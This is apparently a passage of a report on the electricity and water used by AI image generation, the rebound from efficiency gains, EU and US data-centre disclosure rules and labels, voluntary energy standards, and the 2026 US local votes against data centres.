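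Some rebound seems likely. Most people who make casual images pay nothing for each one, so a saving reaches them as a shorter wait or a higher limit. In March 2025, Altman said OpenAI would limit image generation while it worked on efficiency. Developers do pay for each image. OpenAI cut the price of image input and output by 20% with GPT Image 1.5, and told developers in *New ChatGPT Images is here* that they could make more images for the same budget. A developer who spent the same amount could make 25% more. If energy per image also fell by 20%, making those extra images would cancel the whole energy saving, a rebound of 100%.

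OpenAI presents efficiency as a way to do more work, not to use less electricity. Friar writes that better models, software and hardware give the company "room to serve more work from the capacity we build and buy". While chips are scarce, energy saved on images will probably go to other work, so the rebound may be in coding or research rather than in the number of images generated.

Nobody appears to have measured the rebound for image generation, meaning the extra images people make because models have become more efficient. Measuring it would require the energy per image for each model, a weekly image count that always covers the same products, and an estimate of how many images people would have made without the efficiency gains. OpenAI could estimate the last of these by giving a random group of users a longer wait or a lower limit and comparing how many images they and other users make.

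Even a complete rebound would not necessarily make images a bigger driver of data-centre construction. OpenAI's image count doubled about every seven months between the Ghibli trend and September 2026, or slightly more than tripled each year. The power capacity of its data centres tripled in both 2024 and 2025, and forecasts for 2026 imply growth of 2.5 to 3 times. At those rates, images would take only a slightly larger share of OpenAI's capacity each year, even if efficiency did not improve. Their share would shrink if the energy per image fell by a quarter or more each year.

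## How governments and the public have responded

No government appears to tax, ration or label AI image generation. Governments do regulate data centres, and the EU requires AI developers to document how much energy their models use, but none of these rules would reveal the energy used to make an image. Public opposition has also focused on data centres. On 3 November 2026, US voters sided against them in 40 of 41 local ballot measures, and opponents cited electricity bills, water use and pollution.

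### Advice and limits on use

In June 2026, UN University advised people to use "the lightest model and lowest-energy format that meets the task". A short text answer could replace an illustration in a work document but not a 1980s-style selfie, so for casual images the advice means using a smaller model, a lower resolution or fewer attempts.

Users can follow this advice only if the app gives them a choice, and according to the university's press release, product defaults determine most of these choices without users seeing it. Aczel and colleagues so want providers to make low resolution the default, offer visible low-energy modes and tell users when a choice will raise energy use substantially. A default probably saves more energy than advice because it affects everyone who leaves the settings alone. In the bench tests of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, halving an image's width and height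 cut energy use by 71%.

Cutting the energy used per image by a quarter would save about 150 GWh a year at OpenAI's November 2026 rate of image generation, assuming 2.9 Wh per image. Aczel and colleagues estimate that a "concise mode" for ChatGPT's text replies, which also cut energy per prompt by a quarter, would save 87 to 98 GWh.

Default settings matter even more for video. Aczel and colleagues calculate that halving a clip's width and height cuts its energy use to about a sixteenth, and halving the number of frames cuts it to about a quarter, though the video looks worse. Halving the width and height would bring their 415 Wh clip down to 26 Wh, which is still as much as nine typical images.

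UNESCO, the UN's education and science agency, and University College London gave similar advice. TechRepublic's *UNESCO Report Warns of AI’s Soaring Energy Use* describes tests in which small, specialised language models used up to 90% less energy than large general ones without losing accuracy. Those tests covered only text, but some of the most efficient image models in the University of Florence's bench tests also produced good pictures.

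Aczel and colleagues also call for "resource budgets" (caps on tokens, chip hours or kilowatt-hours) to limit the rebound effect. While chips are scarce, a cap on images alone would probably free chips for coding or research, as the closure of Sora did. A cap on a company's total electricity would limit its overall consumption but let it decide how much to use for images.

No government appears to have adopted either kind of cap. OpenAI and Google set the daily image limits in ChatGPT and Gemini themselves, and can raise them whenever they have more capacity.

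### Energy use in the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act comes closest to requiring the missing information. Its Annex XI requires developers of general-purpose models to document the "known or estimated energy consumption of the model". Germany's regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, explains in *Energy and resource efficiency* that developers who don't know the figure can estimate it from the computing resources used.

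This documentation is unlikely to show how much energy image generation uses. The annex requires a figure for a model's energy consumption, not for each task, and doesn't specify whether it should cover training, inference or both. If a developer reported only training, the figure would leave out most of the energy used by a popular image service. Regulators can ask to see the documentation, but the developer doesn't have to publish it.

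Article 40 of the Act also provides for technical standards on reporting AI systems' use of resources and on the "energy-efficient development of general-purpose AI models" (quoted in Arcep, 2025). Arcep, France's telecoms regulator, suggests that this work could include a common framework for measuring environmental impact. A standard that covered only how companies develop models would again leave out most of the energy used for casual images.

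In May 2026, the European Commission closed a consultation on how to measure the energy AI uses in training and inference, according to Digital Watch's *EU consultation closes on AI energy measurement*. The consultation is part of a study that could lead to an energy and emissions label for AI. If the label graded image generation as a separate task, people could compare commercial generators for the first time. But MLex's *AI model providers might face EU energy-efficiency labeling system* reports that the Commission lacks a legal basis for such a label under the AI Act. A compulsory label would therefore probably need new legislation.

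### Reports and labels for EU data centres

The EU requires operators of data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment to report their energy use, water intake and reuse of waste heat, according to Landmark Chambers, a group of British barristers. The public sees only national totals, because a 2024 regulation makes the figures for individual data centres confidential.

In *How Big Tech wrote secrecy into EU law*, Schmidt and Joyner (2026) traced the confidentiality clause to identical proposals from Microsoft and DigitalEurope, a lobby group whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta. The Commission adopted the wording almost unchanged. It told the journalists that confidentiality had always been part of its plan, although the first draft said only that it would publish the data "in aggregated form". Ten legal scholars said the clause could breach EU transparency rules.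 In May 2026, 35 members of the European Parliament asked the Commission to remove the clause (Joyner and Schmidt, 2026, *MEPs demand Commission scrap ‘unlawful’ secrecy on data centre environmental footprint*).

Sources close to the Commission told Schmidt and Joyner that the Commission feared operators would stop reporting if their figures became public. But only about 770 data centres, 36% of those eligible, had reported under the confidential system, and the Commission considered 80% of the data reliable. Compliance was poor even with confidentiality, although publication could have made it worse.

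A new label will make some information about individual sites public. The Commission proposed the rating scheme on 21 September 2026, and The Brussels Times' *EU eyes tighter control on data centre power as demand surges* (2026) reports that the European Parliament and the Council would have two months to examine it. Linklaters' *Sustainability labelling for European data centres* (2026) describes the July draft, under which each data centre would receive two grades from A to G:

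| Grade | Power usage effectiveness (PUE) | Water usage effectiveness (WUE) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1.15 or less | 0.10 litres per kWh or less |
| G | More than 1.90 | More than 1.00 litre per kWh |

A data centre that matched Google's worldwide averages, a power usage effectiveness (PUE) of 1.09 and 1.15 litres of water per kilowatt-hour, would get an A for energy and, if it used fresh water, a G for water. It might exceed the G threshold by a wider margin, because the draft bases the water grade on the water a site takes in, which is more than it consumes.

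The label would be a poor guide to the energy used per image, because a data centre could get an A while running a wasteful image model. Cutting a site's PUE from 1.90 to 1.15 reduces the total electricity for the same computing by 39%, whereas changing the image size and number of steps in Stable Diffusion 3.5 alters the energy per image 16-fold. Uptime Intelligence's *Draft EED delegated regulation sidesteps critical issues* (2026) criticised an earlier draft for ignoring the efficiency of the computing equipment.

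The European Commission is preparing minimum performance standards for data centres, separate from the rating scheme, which sets none. According to its *EU takes steps to rate and set minimum standards for data centres* (2026), a consultation runs until 14 December 2026 and a legislative proposal should follow in the second quarter of 2027.

### Data-centre surveys in the United States

The United States is further behind on collecting this information. On 27 November 2026, the federal Energy Information Administration proposed an annual survey of data centres of 1 MW or more. Voltgrid News' *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (2026) reports that the survey would cover about 1,400 respondents and replace estimates of electricity use with data from each facility. The public can comment until 26 January 2027.

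The survey would begin in 2027 and also cover operating characteristics, according to 商傳媒's *美國擬普查資料中心用電 規模逾 1 百萬瓦設施全納管* (2026), a Taiwanese news report. It describes several related measures:

- An affordability and jobs bill that Congress passed on 1 December would add computing sites to an existing federal electricity survey.
- Federal regulators have approved a proposal for utilities to report customers that use 50 MW or more.
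- The organisation that oversees North American grid reliability has proposed standards for large data centres.

Better totals would help researchers calculate images' share of data-centre electricity, but the energy per image is a much larger source of uncertainty. A facility's total can't reduce that uncertainty unless the operator separates the electricity used for images from the rest. No federal or state rule appears to require this.

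### Voluntary standards

Engineers already have methods that could produce an energy figure for an image. The G7's *Overview of voluntary industry-led, academic, or multistakeholder initiatives* (2026) lists more than a dozen standards, tools and company reports. These are the most relevant to image generation:

| Initiative | Organisation | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| AI Energy Score | Salesforce, Hugging Face, Cohere and Carnegie Mellon University | Energy a model uses for set tasks on set hardware |
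| ML.ENERGY | University of Michigan | Energy a model uses under realistic service conditions |
| Software Carbon Intensity for AI | Green Software Foundation | Carbon emissions per unit of work |
| IEEE P7100 | IEEE, an engineers' association | Energy, water, carbon, materials and computing efficiency |
| ITU-T L.1801 | Two telecoms standards bodies, ITU and ETSI | Environmental impact over the whole life cycle |

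AI Energy Score would be the easiest for ordinary users to understand, because it turns the results into a ranking and a label. Its fixed hardware makes comparisons between models fair, but also means the result won't match the energy used by a live service with different chips, batch sizes and spare machines. The score relies on CodeCarbon, the program behind several of the bench measurements, so it has the same measurement gaps. Researchers can test open models themselves, but they would need OpenAI's or Google's cooperation to test a closed one.

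IEEE P7100 includes methods for separating AI work from other computing on shared equipment, a problem that matters more for commercial services. A company that ran image and text generation on the same machines would face a similar problem in dividing the electricity between them.

These initiatives are voluntary, so companies decide what to report. Google and Mistral both covered text in their reports, which are on the G7's list, but they are not obliged to do the same for images.

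### Votes on data centres

Where to put data centres became a national political issue in the United States in 2026. In June, Baustin (2026) reported in *California city on track to pass ballot measure banning data centers* that voters in Monterey Park, a city of 60,000 near Los Angeles, appeared set to approve California's first permanent ban. In August, Levy (2026) reported that opposition was disrupting companies' plans and had led President Donald Trump to defend the industry, in *Data center controversies have transformed midterms. Here's where different groups stand*.

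The largest test of public support for data centres came on 3 November, when voters in 10 states decided 41 local measures that would restrict construction in different ways, according to a CNBC count cited in *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (Political Wire, 2026). Voters sided against data centres in 40 of them (Stanciuc, 2026, *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes*). The exception was Harwood, North Dakota.

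Opponents of data centres were mainly worried about local effects. *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) reports anger over utility bills, water use and air pollution. It also notes that Black environmental organisers had fought on these issues for years. *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026) adds concerns about land use, local control and AI's effect on the economy.

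In Texas, tax breaks were a major complaint. Ruddock (2026) writes in *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* that Senator-elect James Talarico wants to end a sales-tax exemption for data centres that could cost the state about $3.3 billion. Governor-elect Gina Hinojosa had called for a moratorium until the legislature could pass restrictions. A campaigner in El Paso told Ruddock that rural voters resented the state giving billions to data centres while schools closed.

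These objections apply equally to data centres used to generate selfies and those used to write software. The projects are also much larger than image generation alone would need. In Janesville, Wisconsin, a measure on the November ballot would require voters' approval for any project above $450 million on undeveloped parts of a former industrial site. Ballotpedia (2026) reports that one developer had proposed an 800 MW data-centre campus there. In the middle scenario, generating all of OpenAI's images draws an average of about 69 MW, less than a tenth of that campus's capacity.

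The results are strong evidence of opposition in the places that voted, but those places aren't a fair sample of the country, since a measure is more likely to reach the ballot where people already object to a project. National opinion looked more divided in September 2025, when 44% of Americans polled said they would welcome a data centre nearby (Fortune, 2025).

A local ban on data centres wouldn't necessarily reduce the number of images people make, because a company can generate them in another town. If enough places refused data centres, chips could become scarcer and more expensive, and companies might then offer fewer free images. That would be a side effect, since none of the reported objections was about images.

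Politicians in Washington have mostly addressed the cost to electricity customers. Patel (2026) reports in *White House Expands Data Center Ratepayer Pledge* that the White House expanded a pledge in July 2026 to protect these customers from data centres' grid costs, and that members of Congress moved to put similar protections into law. After the November votes, Senator Ed Markey predicted that technology executives would have to "plant new forests for all of the subpoenas". A subpoena could force a company to disclose how much energy it uses to generate images, but nobody appears to have sought that data.

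Limits on the electricity grid have stopped projects elsewhere. The UN University reports that data centres used 21% of Ireland's metered electricity in 2023, more than all urban households combined, and that the grid operator paused new approvals around Dublin until 2028. It also describes water disputes in Querétaro, Mexico, and in Uruguay, where plans for a data centre coincided with a drought that left Montevideo's tap water unsafe to drink.

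### Whether concern changes people's own use

Polls about data centre construction don't show whether people connect their own AI use to environmental harm, because someone can oppose a data centre near their home and still make AI portraits. No published survey appears to have tracked whether people who make that connection then generate fewer images.

The closest evidence comes from a small experiment by Paludan and colleagues. Some design students said in interviews that they became more open to rough drafts after learning that these saved energy, but they might not have acted on this later.

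OpenAI's weekly image count rose by a third between September and November 2026, a period that included press criticism of the 1980s portraits and the votes against data centres. Concern didn't stop the overall growth, though some people may still have cut back. A provider could test this by showing an energy estimate to a random half of its users and comparing how many images each half made.

People lack the information they need to choose a less wasteful image generator. "If there’s no transparency, we have no choice," Ana Pinheiro Privette, a former Amazon sustainability official, told the Associated Press in an article carried by ABC News.

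Aczel and colleagues give an example of a possible notice to users by printing estimated electricity, carbon, water and land footprints under a picture made with ChatGPT. The figures are their estimates for a typical image, not measurements of that particular one. A similar notice in an app could give people a sense of scale, but it would need real data for each model to help them choose between generators.

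### Casual images in political arguments

Critics sometimes cite casual images to argue that data centres do serious harm for trivial benefits. During the September 2026 portrait craze, Hindustan Times' *AI 1980s photo trend* (2026) listed climate impact among three things to consider before joining in and warned that data centres worsen water shortages. The article's photograph was taken from the construction site of a Google and Adani data centre in Visakhapatnam, India.

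The portraits can't be the reason for that project, because the photograph dates from 3 August, about a month before the trend spread, and most people seem to have made their portraits with ChatGPT, not Google's Gemini. The article could still make readers think about the water that data centres use.

Aczel and colleagues make a broader argument about fairness, writing that the resources behind "verbose chat responses, AI-crafted images, or high-fidelity videos" may be unavailable to communities without reliable power or clean water. Their argument is most persuasive where a data centre and its neighbours share a strained grid or water supply, since electricity saved in Virginia can't reach a village in another country that has no grid connection.

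There is no clear evidence that arguments about trivial images have changed policy. The politicians and campaigners quoted in coverage of the November votes talked about bills, pollution, tax breaks and local control. Neither the UN University's June report nor the September portraits could have prompted the EU's work, because the Commission had published a draft of its data-centre label by April and closed its consultation on AI energy in May. The proposed US survey came later, but its stated purpose is to replace estimates of data centres' electricity use.

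Casual image generation could still affect how people vote, even if officials don't mention it when explaining their decisions. Someone who might accept a data centre for medical research could object to one that makes caricatures. Researchers could test this by describing the same proposed data centre to two groups of voters, mentioning casual images to only one group, and comparing the groups' support for it.
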